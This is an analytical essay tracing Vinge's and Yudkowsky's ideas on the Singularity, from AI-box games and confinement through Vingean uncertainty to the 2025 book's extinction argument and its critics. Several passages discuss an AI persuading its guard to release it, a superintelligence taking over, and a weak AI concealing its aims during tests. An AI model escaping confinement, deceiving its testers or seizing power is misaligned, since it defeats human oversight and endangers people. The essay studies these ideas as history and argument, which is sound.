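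Yudkowsky tested a related idea in March 2002. He played a confined AI and talked with a volunteer gatekeeper who could choose to release it. According to Timelines, this gatekeeper let the AI out, as did two others in July 2002 and August 2005. Yudkowsky later said he had also lost two games. The games are evidence that a person guarding an AI may be a weak point, even when the person playing the AI thinks no faster than the guard. They do not show that every form of confinement fails.

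Vinge had a different objection to rules such as Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competitors would prefer the dangerous kind. He still found the idea attractive, and imagined a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities that could grant every safe wish and have 99.9% of its time left over. He wrote that people would live among benevolent gods in a world they never really understood, and that one of his own wishes might be to become a god himself.

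Yudkowsky also rejected fixed rules, but his reasons changed. In 1998 he expected a superintelligence to drop any goal that its programmers had merely imposed. By the time he revised the *Principles* in April 2001, he thought programmers could give an AI lasting goals. But he did not think it enough to specify "some particular brand of altruism", and wanted the AI to equal or exceed human ability in moral philosophy.

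This approach avoids part of Vinge's objection. A machine bound by a rule has fewer actions to choose from than one without it, but an AI whose goal is to help people need not be less capable than one with a different goal. Its makers still have to work out how to give it that goal, and a competitor who skips this step may finish sooner.

### Extinction, servitude and Good's rule

Vinge thought that if nobody could prevent or confine the Singularity, the result might be "pretty bad", and that human extinction was one possibility. Yudkowsky had come to accept that possibility by 1998, and in the *Principles* he tried to reconcile his readers to it. He used the name "Shiva-Singularity", after the Hindu god associated with destruction, for a Singularity in which any superintelligence was certain to kill everyone. He suggested that all of humanity might still share it as a goal, because dying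 to create something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age or in a war.

That comparison leaves out the people who would otherwise have lived full lives and had children. It also assumes that the superintelligence would be something better, which Yudkowsky no longer took for granted. By September 2000 he thought that designers should try to prevent that outcome, but he kept the passage when he revised the *Principles* in April 2001.

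Vinge thought that extinction might not be the most frightening outcome. He suggested that the new world would still have uses for minds of roughly human ability, as controllers in machines or as parts of larger minds. Some might do nothing but process signals and would be "more like whales than humans". Others might seem very human but be so single-mindedly devoted to their work that people today would put them in a mental hospital. They would not have to be flesh and blood, but they might be the closest thing left to humanity.

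Yudkowsky doesn't discuss this possibility in the *Principles*. The closest he comes is to reject futures in which the first group to develop the technology rules the universe while everyone else scrapes a living or dies. He thought the forces involved would be too large to treat some people differently from others. But Vinge was describing minds that a superintelligence makes or keeps because they are useful, and a superintelligence could use such minds while treating all humans alike.

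Vinge found a more hopeful possibility in a principle he remembered from I. J. Good, though he could not find where Good had published it. Under this "Meta-Golden Rule", each mind should treat its inferiors as it would like its superiors to treat it. Vinge called the idea wonderful and paradoxical, but most of his friends did not believe it, because it is hard to explain what a powerful mind would gain by being kind.

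Suppose being kind sets a mind back by *c*, the mind has a chance *q* of one day meeting a superior, and kind treatment by that superior would benefit it by *b*. If the mind's own kindness raises the chance of such treatment by *d*, it has a net gain from being kind when *q* × *d* × *b* is greater than *c*. If the superior doesn't know how the mind behaved, or doesn't care, *d* is zero and the mind never has a net gain from being kind.

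Yudkowsky did not discuss Good's rule in the *Principles*, but one of his sixteen Zone Barriers, the Mortal/Singularity Compact, offers a way to make *d* greater than zero, because a few races can check how earlier superintelligences behaved. When he turned to Friendly AI, he hoped that a superintelligence would respect people's choices because its designers had given it that goal. It would not need to fear or hope for anything from a superior.

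### Vinge's case for amplifying human beings

Vinge's best hope was that people would "become their own successors" by increasing their own intelligence. He called this intelligence amplification, or IA, and thought it was probably a much easier way to reach superhumanity than pure AI. He wrote that the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans, so adding to human abilities should be easier than first working out what humans are and then building machines that match them.

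He also thought amplification was already happening, mostly without anyone recognizing it. Every improvement in people's access to information made them a little more capable, and a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. He wanted researchers to treat work on networks and interfaces as seriously as AI. He suggested software that combined an artist's taste with a computer's ability to produce images, and tools that would let a group work as a single organism.

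Some of Vinge's proposals involved direct links to the brain. He thought a connection carrying only 100 bits a second would greatly help people who had lost their speech or movement to a stroke. The optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second, but using it would require a detailed map of the visual system and a vast number of precisely placed electrodes. He therefore suggested experiments in which animal embryos developed with access to an artificial network, so that the brain would grow around the connection.

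Vinge suggested that chess tournaments admit teams of people and computers, and this has since been tried. In 1998 the world champion Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer, and in later tournaments such teams beat computers playing alone. In chess, at least, amplification worked for a time, but people contributed less and less to the teams because the programs kept improving and they did not.

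Vinge had hoped to find that amplification was the safer route, but admitted that he had not. A reader of his draft pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Millions of years of evolution have also made humans treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be much kinder. Even if all of humanity woke up together through the internet, some people would see it as a nightmare.

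Vinge saw a further problem even if everything went well. A mind that never grew could not live forever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a repeating tape loop. But a mind that kept growing might eventually have little in common with the person it had been. So even people who became their own successors might not survive in the sense they had hoped for.

### Yudkowsky's change from amplification to AI

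In December 1996, Yudkowsky had ranked intelligence amplification first and AI last. He thought amplification could be quick, writing that producing more people like himself, whom he called "Algernons", would have "a two-year turnaround time if we do it right".

By September 1998 Yudkowsky had reversed the order. On 10 September he wrote that the first people with enhanced brains would simply create AIs, because it is "easier to design a new mind than untangle an evolved one". When a list member asked whether he meant evolving a mind inside a computer, he said no. He thought somebody would have to work out what the brain does and how, and then program it deliberately. He regarded neural networks as a last resort.

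Vinge thought that evolution had done the hardest work by producing the brain, and that people could build on it. Yudkowsky thought that evolution had left the brain too tangled for anyone to redesign easily. Vinge is right about modest gains, since a person can use a computer without anyone knowing how the brain works. Yudkowsky's argument is better if the aim is to keep improving, because the unchanged brain will eventually hold back the rest of the system.

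On 12 September, Hal Finney observed that in *Marooned in Realtime* the Singularity seems to come from technology that joins people into a group mind. Yudkowsky agreed that most of Vinge's fiction was about enhanced humans, and that Powers of pure AI appeared only in *A Fire Upon the Deep*. He thought amplification was better for stories because it was slow. Enhanced people must first improve the technology and then apply it to a brain, while an AI can improve itself directly. An author writing about a pure AI therefore needs "a great big Zone" to contain it. In reality, he expected the Singularity to come from AI, the faster route.

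By August 1999 Yudkowsky had raised his estimate from two years to ten. Robert Bradbury, another member of the Extropians list, had offered better than even odds that adults would be able to enhance their brains by about 2010 to 2015. Yudkowsky replied that this would be too late. He said that to produce a "Specialist", a person with truly enhanced intelligence, doctors would have to start with a child, ideally an infant. He doubted that such a child could help much before the age of 11, and thought the most productive years would be 15 to 17. Adults might need only a few months to adjust, but he expected them to gain self-awareness and self-control more than intelligence.

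Yudkowsky counted himself as a natural example of enhanced intelligence, with signs going back to the age of three. This may explain how he could change his mind about AI so quickly. In 1996 he thought that an AI would need an enhanced designer, and he could keep that belief if he thought such a designer was already at work.

Others on the list preferred amplification because they did not trust AI. One member, who used the name den Otter, wrote in July 1999 that creating a superintelligence and hoping it would be benevolent was "reckless to the point of being suicidal". He wanted researchers to develop uploading and then upload everyone involved in the project at the same time. Another member, Paul, complained that his support for amplification had alienated him from the transhumanist movement.

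Yudkowsky answered them with the dates he expected: nanotechnology by 2015, AI by 2020, the first uploads by 2040 and uploading for the average person by 2060. To wait until 2060, people would have to prevent a nanotechnological war for 45 years, stop him from writing an AI for 40, and stop dictators from uploading themselves for 20. But den Otter had asked only to upload the people in the project, which could happen in 2040 by Yudkowsky's dates. People would then have to prevent a war for 25 years and stop him from writing an AI for 20, and there would be no wait during which dictators could upload themselves first. Yudkowsky's reply therefore made the proposal look harder than it was, although 25 years is still a long time to prevent a war.

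In Appendix A of *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky gave a fuller list of dates, which he called "CRNS", for "Current Rate No Singularity". Each date is when a technology would arrive if progress continued at its present rate and none of the other technologies arrived first to speed it up.

| Technology | Date in *The Plan to Singularity* |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010 or earlier (even odds) |
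| Adults re-engineered to be more rational | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Headbands linking brain and computer | 2020 |
| People enhanced as children begin to contribute | 2030 |
| Uploading | 2040 |
| Uploading for everyone | 2060 |

Yudkowsky gave headbands, which he called "Vingean", the same date as AI, and put more rational adults five years sooner, so his argument for AI also depended on how far people could bring each date forward. He thought that AI was easy to invest in and relatively easy to accelerate. Researchers would need to work twice as fast as they were to have it by 2010, and four times as fast to have it by 2005. Uploading by 2010 would also require progress to be four times as fast, in a field that he thought was much harder to speed up, and nobody could make an enhanced child grow up sooner.

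Yudkowsky also addressed the argument that minds that began as humans might be kinder. He doubted that it mattered whether a grown-up mind had started as "a baby human or a baby AI". Even if it did, he wrote, supporters of uploading should not sabotage AI, because the fight would delay both and make a nanotechnological war more likely. This is a good reason not to sabotage AI projects, but it doesn't show that a researcher who cares about safety should work on AI instead of intelligence amplification.

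List members also disagreed about whether AI was the easier problem. In September 1999 Eugene Leitl wrote that amplification would be "very very hard" and AI comparatively easy, but only if researchers let it develop somewhat as life does. He thought that AI written by human programmers would never matter. Robert Bradbury replied that amplification looked feasible, citing brain implants that already worked and a recent report of a gene that made mice more intelligent.

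AI did come first, but by the method that Yudkowsky regarded as a last resort. Today's leading systems are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of data rather than being programmed by hand. This weakens his 1998 argument that a designed mind would be easier to improve because its makers would understand it, since trained networks are also hard to understand. In 2023, when he no longer expected anyone to make AI safe within a few years, Yudkowsky said in an interview that he hoped for human intelligence enhancement instead.

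### The Plan as an answer to Vinge

Vinge argued that nobody could prevent the Singularity, but added that "we are the initiators". He compared it to an avalanche, which may be unstoppable even though something small sets it off. He thought people could choose the initial conditions and so make the outcome less harmful, but admitted that the right nudge might not be clear.

*The Plan to Singularity* can be read as an answer to that problem. In it, Yudkowsky defined the Singularity as a goal: the existence of at least one superhuman mind with enough power to prevent a catastrophe and decide what to do next. He called his method "navigation", in contrast to the "futurism" of people who only predict. The navigator estimates how likely each future *F* would be after an action *A*, multiplies that probability by the value of the future, and adds up the results:

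value of *A* = sum over all *F* of *P(F* given *A)* × *V(F)*.

In Yudkowsky's example, one action leads to a 30% chance of a nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of a Singularity, and another leads to 20% and 45%. He did not work it out, but if a Singularity is worth 1, a war −1 and anything else 0, the first action is worth 0.20 and the second 0.25. The second is therefore better, because the lower risk of war outweighs the slightly lower chance of a Singularity. Yudkowsky said that he never did the arithmetic. He used the formula as a reminder that what matters is how much an action changes the probabilities.

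Yudkowsky's main concern in the Plan was nanotechnology. He thought that accidental destruction by self-copying machines was less likely than "nanowar", the large-scale military use of nanotechnology. He argued that nuclear weapons have built-in limitations that make nuclear war unlikely, and that nanotechnological weapons would lack them. He expected organizations to race to develop the weapons, keep them from others and use them for blackmail or attack. He admitted that he found it hard to picture the stages of this process, but he expected it to end the world if nobody intervened.

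Yudkowsky therefore set 2010 as the target for a seed AI, an AI that starts out less able than a human and repeatedly improves its own design, though he preferred 2005. Volunteers would develop the basic AI architecture as open-source software, and companies would extend it because it saved them money. The first product would help programmers find errors in their code rather than replace human experts. Later versions would understand programs well enough to improve them, including their own code.

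An institute would pay for the early work, support the volunteers, and fund the final project. Yudkowsky estimated that it would need about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of surviving for three years, with one programmer working on a new programming language and himself on the AI. He hoped that Silicon Valley millionaires would eventually provide most of the money. In *LIST*, Yudkowsky (1999) had already proposed a mailing list through which supporters could pool their time, influence and money. He was "extremely reluctant" to be the institute's founder because he did not think he had the personality for it, but he became one of its three founders less than seven months after the Plan came out.

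The Plan also covered what to do if nanotechnology came first. Yudkowsky wanted designs ready for space stations where some people could survive a war. He also suggested preparing a crude seed AI that would make up for its lack of intelligence with the power of nanotechnological computers. If that failed, supporters could try to enhance human brains with tiny devices attached to the nerve cells. Amplification remained in the Plan as an emergency measure, though he thought weapons would be easier to build than machines that could work safely inside a body.

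Yudkowsky had given a 95% chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020, and later moved the most likely date forward, but 2020 passed without machines of the kind he described. Nobody could have known this in 2000, and a real danger of extinction would have justified some hurry. But the deadline had been his main reason for not waiting, and people could have spent those 20 years preparing without nanotechnology arriving first.

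Yudkowsky took up Vinge's suggestion but changed its purpose. Vinge wanted to set initial conditions that would make the outcome less harmful, whereas the Plan was mainly about making the Singularity happen sooner. Yudkowsky wrote that people could not "afford to be picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get". This argument, like his earlier case for haste, holds only if care can do little to improve the outcome.

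### How the founding texts define the Singularity

Yudkowsky published the *Principles* on 1 January 2000, the same day as the Plan. He defined a "Singularitarian" as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works towards it. Someone else's earlier definition required only the belief that technology would cause a singularity in history. Yudkowsky insisted that the Singularity was a natural event that people would bring about with technology, and said that anyone who identified it with a religious apocalypse should keep the two terms separate.

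Yudkowsky gave Vinge full credit. He again quoted page 47 of *True Names and Other Dangers*, and said the passage still captured "the final heart of the Singularity". He called Vinge's version the "Event Horizon", but did not require readers to accept it. In his view, people should probably take much the same actions whether they believed that nobody can predict anything beyond the Singularity, that it would turn the planet into computers, or merely that it would end poverty.

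He supported the Event Horizon with examples. He argued that a dog could not have understood an ape, or an ape a Neanderthal, and that a hunter-gatherer could not have predicted Socrates, or Socrates the 1800s. The first two examples compare species, but the last two compare periods of history. Socrates had much the same kind of brain as people in the 1800s, so his failure to predict their world would be due to missing knowledge, not lower intelligence.

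Yudkowsky used the examples mainly to make a point about values. He argued that if nearly everyone in the past would have been wrong about the deepest questions, people today are probably wrong too, and smarter minds might do better. He called this his ultimate reason for being a Singularitarian. In the *Principles*, the unpredictability thesis helps to justify creating superhuman minds, whereas Vinge had presented it as a problem for anyone hoping to survive them.

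The Institute's website was online by 14 September 2000, according to Timelines. A blog post, *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), quotes a definition from the Institute that may be later than the first version of the site. According to this definition, people will become able to create smarter-than-human intelligence, perhaps by enhancing the brain, linking it to computers or building an AI. The definition includes these three of Vinge's four routes but omits the fourth, a computer network that wakes up. It explains the name "Singularity" by comparing the failure of "our model of the future" to the failure of physics at the centre of a black hole.

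That is Vinge's comparison, but the quoted passage doesn't mention him. It repeats his thesis that prediction fails, then adds a prediction that the first smart minds will create smarter ones in a process that snowballs. The Institute described itself as "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". If its model of the future really failed at the Singularity, the Institute could not tell donors whether they would be glad of the result.

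By April 2001 the Singularity Institute had begun to address that question. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, an announcement published by the Foresight Institute, Yudkowsky listed the Singularity Institute's subjects as seed AI, Friendly AI and the Singularity, and said that it was starting to promote Friendly AI to other AI projects. Anyone who designs goals to make an AI benevolent assumes that people can predict at least one important thing about a superhuman mind.

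Yudkowsky did not think it mattered much who got credit for the idea. In September 2000, Damien Broderick joked that believers in the Singularity should call themselves "Vernans" out of respect for priority. Yudkowsky replied that nobody cared what he or Vinge thought unless one of them happened to be right, because the important thing was the event itself.

### Yudkowsky's position on each option

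Where the table says "not addressed", Yudkowsky's silence does not mean that he agreed with Vinge.

| Option | Vinge's view in 1993 | Yudkowsky's position | Date and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never happens | Possible, and perhaps a golden age | Resisted | 2000: the only alternative is destruction |
| Governments ban it | A ban would fail | Resisted | 2000: a ban would fail and do harm |
| People confine the machine | Impractical | Resisted | 2002: his games suggested that a guard might release it |
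| The machine has fixed rules | Safe rules would make it less able | Resisted, for changing reasons | 1998: imposed goals would disappear; 2001: an AI needs to be able to improve on its makers' ethics |
| Humans die out | Possible | Changed over time | 1998: possible, and perhaps right; September 2000: designers should prevent it |
| Humans survive in subordinate roles | Possible, and perhaps worse than extinction | Not addressed | He rejected only a future in which some people rule the rest |
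| Superiors follow the Meta-Golden Rule | Attractive but hard to justify | Not addressed | In 1998 he gave a similar idea a low probability |
| Humans amplify themselves | Probably easier than AI, but not clearly safer | Changed over time | 1996: first choice; from 1998: too slow |
| Humans become their own successors | The best outcome to hope for | Accepted as a hope | 2000: endless growth for everyone, probably with the help of an AI |

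## Yudkowsky's later distinction between predicting actions and predicting results

In January 2000 Yudkowsky still supported Vinge's "Event Horizon" with examples of his own. By September 2007 he treated it as Vinge's view and listed himself as an advocate of a different one.

### Three meanings of "Singularity"

Yudkowsky made this division in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, a short essay that MIRI (2007), then called the Singularity Institute, published on its blog. He complained that people were mashing separate ideas into "Singularity paste". For each idea, he gave a core claim and a strong claim.

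| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will differ from the present more than people expect | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than human will create a future that differs in kind | To know what such a mind would do, one must be at least as smart, so the future is "absolutely unpredictable" | Vernor Vinge |
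| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to become smarter still | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement, and superintelligence soon follows | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky thought that the core claims support each other but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who extends the trend in computer chips to 2099 is predicting what superhuman minds will achieve, which is impossible under the event horizon claim. They also assume that those minds will work at the pace of human engineers, which contradicts the intelligence explosion claim. These two claims also conflict with each other, because expecting superintelligence to keep rising until it nears physical limits is a prediction about the world after smarter minds exist.

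Yudkowsky compared the strong claim he favoured to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement leads on average to *k* more of the same size. If *k* is below 1, one improvement produces 1/(1 − *k*) in total, counting itself, which is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when *k* is 0.99. If *k* is above 1, the improvements multiply until something stops them. This claim is about how fast intelligence grows, and its truth doesn't depend on whether people understand each step.

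In his summary, Yudkowsky credits Vinge with one of the three core claims, but Vinge drew on all three in his 1993 essay. Vinge opens with the acceleration of technological progress, names the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as the precise cause of the coming change, and quotes Good on machines that design better machines.

The strong claim fits Vinge's essay less well. He never stated there that only an equal mind can predict a mind. Yudkowsky supplied that rule and illustrated it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. "Absolutely unpredictable" also goes further than Vinge did, since he offered guesses in the essay about merged and copied selves.

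Later writers mistook the summary for Vinge's own words. On LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's blogging, the wiki page *Singularity* attributes the rule about equal minds to Vinge. The *FAI FAQ draft*, an introductory text on the same site, credits the phrase "event horizon" to the 1993 essay. A commenter objected that the essay mentions neither event horizons nor black holes. Vinge had made the comparison with a black hole in *Omni*, ten years before the essay.

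### A ride to the airport

Once Yudkowsky had given up the idea that people can know nothing about a smarter mind, he had to explain what they can know. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) starts by asking what he believes about Kasparov that he doesn't believe about a lesser chess grandmaster, whom he calls Mr. G. He can only guess either player's next move by looking for the best move he can find himself, so he would make the same guess for both.

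Yudkowsky answers that he expects a game between them to end in one of the vast number of positions that count as a win for Kasparov, though he cannot say which one. His prediction can turn out false, because the game could also end in a draw or a win for Mr. G.

Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't tell at any junction which way the friend will turn, but he is confident that they will arrive, and he would be just as confident if the friend lived in another district. He relies on knowing that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the streets. He doesn't work forward from the present situation, as astronomers do when they predict an eclipse from the current positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon.

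The philosopher Daniel Dennett had proposed something similar in 1971. He suggested that people can predict a chess computer's moves without knowing how it works, by assuming that it will make the most rational one. This requires them to find the most rational move themselves, whereas Yudkowsky's passenger only has to predict where the journey ends.

One reader of the post objected that nobody can calculate a pinball's path, yet everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom, even though gravity isn't intelligent. The reader is right about the path. AI Impacts, a research group, calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold at each collision, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as the table's disks after 12 bounces.

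Another reader explained why Kasparov is different. Someone who knew the odds of every bounce could work out that the ball will reach the bottom. But to work out that Kasparov will win, a spectator has to know that he is trying to win, not just the odds they would give for each of his moves.

A third reader thought there was nothing remarkable to explain. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, its owner can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The temperature is predictable because the thermostat keeps correcting any deviation from 20°C.

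This is a good objection to treating the situation as mysterious. It also shows that a system doesn't need a superior mind to have predictable results and unpredictable actions, since a thermostat is far simpler than its owner. Intelligence adds the ability to deal with more kinds of obstacle. A thermostat, for example, cannot get up and close a window.

### The chess example in numbers

Chess ratings make it possible to say how confident a spectator should be. Under the formula named after the physicist Arpad Elo, a player rated *D* points below an opponent has an expected score of

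1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½.

| Rating gap | Weaker player's expected score | Expected points from 10,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.36 | about 3,600 |
| 400 | 0.09 | about 910 |
| 800 | 0.01 | about 99 |
| 1,300 | 0.0006 | about 6 |

A club player rated 1,500 can expect to score one point in about 1,800 games against a world champion rated 2,800, or a single draw in about 900 if he never wins. These figures are extrapolations, since players so far apart seldom meet in serious games. The post *Just how good are modern chess computers* gives an even lower estimate. Its author expects to lose every one of 10,000 games against Magnus Carlsen, barring something like a stroke.

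The club player still can't predict all of the champion's moves, though he may guess many of them, such as an obvious recapture. Even if he had an 80% chance of guessing each move, his chance of guessing 40 in a row would be about 1 in 7,500, and a few misses are enough to lose.

*Vingean uncertainty* gives the general argument. It is an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI. Anyone who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves, so a weaker player must fail to predict some of them. The article calls this rule "Vinge's Law" and quotes page 47 of *True Names and Other Dangers*, the passage Yudkowsky had been citing since 1998. The rule is more careful than the one in *Three Major Singularity Schools* because it covers only exact actions. The article explicitly rejects the idea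 that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

Arbital calls the resulting state of mind "Vingean uncertainty." As a spectator comes to think more highly of a chess program, he becomes less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win.

This kind of uncertainty differs from uncertainty about a random process. Suppose that in every position a spectator gives a probability for each move Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The spectator then gives the same probabilities for either program's next move but expects very different results. If he fails to recognize some blunders and gives them a total probability of 10% in each position, RandomBlue will blunder about four times in 40 moves. Its chance of making no blunders is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. Deep Blue avoids these moves because it can detect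 that they are bad.

The spectator should also react differently to surprising moves from the two players. When Deep Blue makes a move he thought unlikely, he should suspect that it has found something better than he saw, and raise his estimate of its chances of winning. When RandomBlue does, he should lower his estimate, because it has probably picked a bad move by chance.

Yudkowsky wanted to apply this reasoning to AIs that design other AIs. A designer can't list in advance everything a smarter successor will do, so it cannot approve the actions one at a time. It has to establish something general, such as

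for every action *a*: if the successor takes *a*, then *a* serves the goal *G*.

A natural way for a designer to justify trusting its successor is to show that the successor acts only on what it can prove, and that whatever it can prove is true. But the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that no consistent system of ordinary arithmetic can prove that everything it proves is true. A designer that reasons by such a system therefore cannot fully justify trusting a successor that reasons in the same way. By 2011 Yudkowsky was working on this obstacle. He now saw that any mind that wants to improve itself faces a version of the problem Vinge had raised about how humans could foresee their successors.

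### What the chess example takes for granted

The champion's victory is predictable because spectators know what he wants. Suppose instead that there is only a probability *q* that he is trying to win, and that otherwise he is trying to lose, which he can always do by resigning. The club player's expected score is then about

*q* × 0.0006 + (1 − *q*) × 1.

If *q* is 90%, the club player can expect about 0.1 points a game, nearly 180 times as many as before. If *q* is 50%, nobody can predict who will win, although the gap in skill is unchanged. Making the champion stronger wouldn't make the result easier to predict, because he would become better at whichever thing he was trying to do.

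An observer who doesn't know an agent's goal can sometimes infer it from earlier results. Arbital suggests looking for a short description of what the agent's actions have brought about so far, and expecting more of the same. This works for a driver who has gone to the airport every morning for a year, but it fails for a pool hustler, who loses games for small bets on purpose so that his opponent will raise the stakes.

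Even when a mind's goals are unknown, an observer can predict some of its methods. In an example on Arbital, people find a huge alien machine. They can tell from its metal pipes and superconducting cables that it was designed well and that it distributes energy, though they don't know what the energy is for. Energy is useful for nearly any goal, an example of what Yudkowsky and others call instrumental convergence.

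The power of such a mind is harder to measure. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, another post from 2008, Yudkowsky proposed calculating the fraction of possible outcomes that the agent would like at least as much as the one it achieved. If only one outcome in a million is as good, the agent has hit a very small target. But the calculation requires knowing how the agent ranks outcomes. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy accepts that people could know an AI's final goal and still be unable to predict its actions, but adds that in most real cases they may not know the goal precisely either.

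Chess also has fixed rules. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do but knows that it won't knock over the board. A superintelligence acting in the world has no fixed list of legal moves. People might therefore overlook ways for it to win. They might also credit it with results that nobody can achieve, such as predicting a pinball's path for 20 bounces.

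Finally, a rating summarizes many games that players have already played. Humanity has no record of contests with a superintelligence, so nobody can use a rating to measure the gap, or even be sure that greater intelligence would decide the contest. *Playing in the dark*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some political conflicts have no solution for a cleverer player to find. Its example is Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, whose brilliant young analysts reasoned carefully about the Vietnam War and still met with catastrophe. They had no reliable way to measure progress toward their goal.

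This is a fair warning against assuming that every conflict is like chess. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because McNamara's analysts were no smarter than the ablest people on the other side, and they had to work through a government they did not control. An AI might also avoid the political contest, for instance by inventing a weapon.

### The autobiographical posts of 2008

In the autumn of 2008 Yudkowsky also wrote about how he had come to misjudge what superhuman minds would want. The LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* lists eleven of these posts and dates the period they cover to roughly 2000–2003.

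In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky recalls that his parents used to tell him that experience and wisdom mattered more than intelligence. He reacted by valuing intelligence above everything. When someone later asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he took the question as a repeat of his parents' argument and dismissed it. He concluded that superintelligence "would necessarily imply supermorality".

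His posts from 1996 confirm that he held this view, but not his explanation of why he held it, which depends on his memory of his childhood. A summary for the *Rationality Reading Group*, an online book club, says he had a history of being rewarded for the belief, but in his own account his parents kept contradicting it.

The recollection is less reliable about where Yudkowsky got the idea of the Singularity. In the version later printed in a book, he writes that in 1996 he "encountered the concept of intelligence explosion" and knew at once what he would do with the rest of his life. His 1998 account describes the same moment of decision, but there it follows Vinge's sentence about the failure of extrapolation, which doesn't mention a feedback loop. The later version omits Vinge and calls the idea by the name of the school Yudkowsky had since joined. The 1998 account is better evidence because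 he wrote it much closer to the event.

He also remembers his younger self as more modest than the posts show. He writes that in 1995 he drew no line between himself and other people and was careful to call himself stupid too. But by December 1996 he was counting himself among the mentally enhanced "Algernons" and telling his critics that their arguments came from a "merely human mind". His attitude may have changed in that year, or he may have remembered his principles accurately but forgotten how he sounded.

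In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) says that at age nine he read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a reply to writers who predicted famine and wanted to restrict new technology. The book left him "allergized" to anyone who said technology has risks as well as benefits, and he assumed such people secretly wanted to regulate it out of existence. This helps to explain why, in *The Plan to Singularity*, he planned to evade limits on AI research. In the comments on the 2008 post, he added that nuclear weapons had never struck him as likely to kill everyone, which matches what he wrote in the Plan.

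Yudkowsky had begun to revise his views on the Powers by September 1998, so his change of mind was earlier and more gradual than the wiki's dates suggest. The 2008 posts are most useful for understanding why he made his mistakes, but the older documents are a better guide to when he changed his mind.

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, judges Yudkowsky's early work more harshly than he does. It argues that a dramatic and confident belief about technology guided his work at every stage, and that the older beliefs turned out to be wrong. His nanotechnology forecasts support this, but his early writings also express doubt. In 1998 he admitted that he did not have "the vaguest idea" what would happen to humanity.

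In his early writing, Yudkowsky was right to expect that a superintelligence would be good at achieving its goals, but he was wrong to take for granted what those goals would be.

### The argument of the 2025 book

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, predict a result without claiming to know the steps that lead to it. They distinguish hard predictions from easy ones. When someone drops an ice cube into hot water, it is hard to predict where each molecule will go but easy to predict that the ice will melt. Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't know when superintelligence will arrive or how it would defeat humanity, but they are confident that it would if anyone built it with present methods.

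The ice cube is more like the pinball than like Kasparov, because nothing in the glass is trying to melt the ice. The prediction about AI differs from these because it involves a mind pursuing an unknown goal. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives an AI strange preferences that its makers did not choose and cannot foresee. They can predict the result without knowing these preferences if nearly all of them lead to it. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more matter and energy, and few goals are best achieved by leaving people alive and in possession of the Earth. In 1998 Yudkowsky did not know whether superintelligences would need people's atoms. In the book, he and Soares argue that they would have a use for them.

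One can write the prediction as a sum over the possible goals *g*:

chance of extinction = sum over all *g* of *P(g)* × *P*(extinction given *g*).

In chess there is only one goal to consider. The book's argument works if an AI is almost certain to have a goal that leads to extinction. If the probability of such a goal is 95%, and each such goal leads to extinction 99% of the time, the chance of extinction from these goals alone is 94%. If the probability is only 50%, that chance is just under 50%. The argument therefore depends on how likely training is to produce each goal, which can't be determined by counting the goals a mind could have. Developers select and correct AIs, however clumsily, rather than drawing them at random from all possible minds.

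The philosopher William MacAskill made this point in a review of the book in September 2025. He argued that Yudkowsky and Soares move too quickly from claiming that alignment will be imperfect to claiming that it will fail catastrophically. An AI might want something slightly different from what its makers intended and still not want to take over, for instance because it dislikes risk. He also rejected their comparison between training and evolution, because developers can examine an AI, test it and change the training, while evolution had no foresight.

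MacAskill also thought that the argument depends too heavily on a sudden leap in ability. If AIs improve gradually, people can study the weaker ones and use them against a stronger one. In chess terms, with help from an AI rated only 100 points below its opponent, humanity could expect to score 0.36, instead of the 0.0006 it would expect if it were 1,300 points behind. Those are still poor odds for a game that people must not lose, and they depend on the helper being on humanity's side.

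Neither objection requires predicting the AI's moves. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that tests on weak AIs may reveal little about strong ones, because a weak AI has no chance of taking over and so no reason to try. If they are right, developers are like the hustler's opponent, who has watched many games but none in which the hustler had a reason to win.
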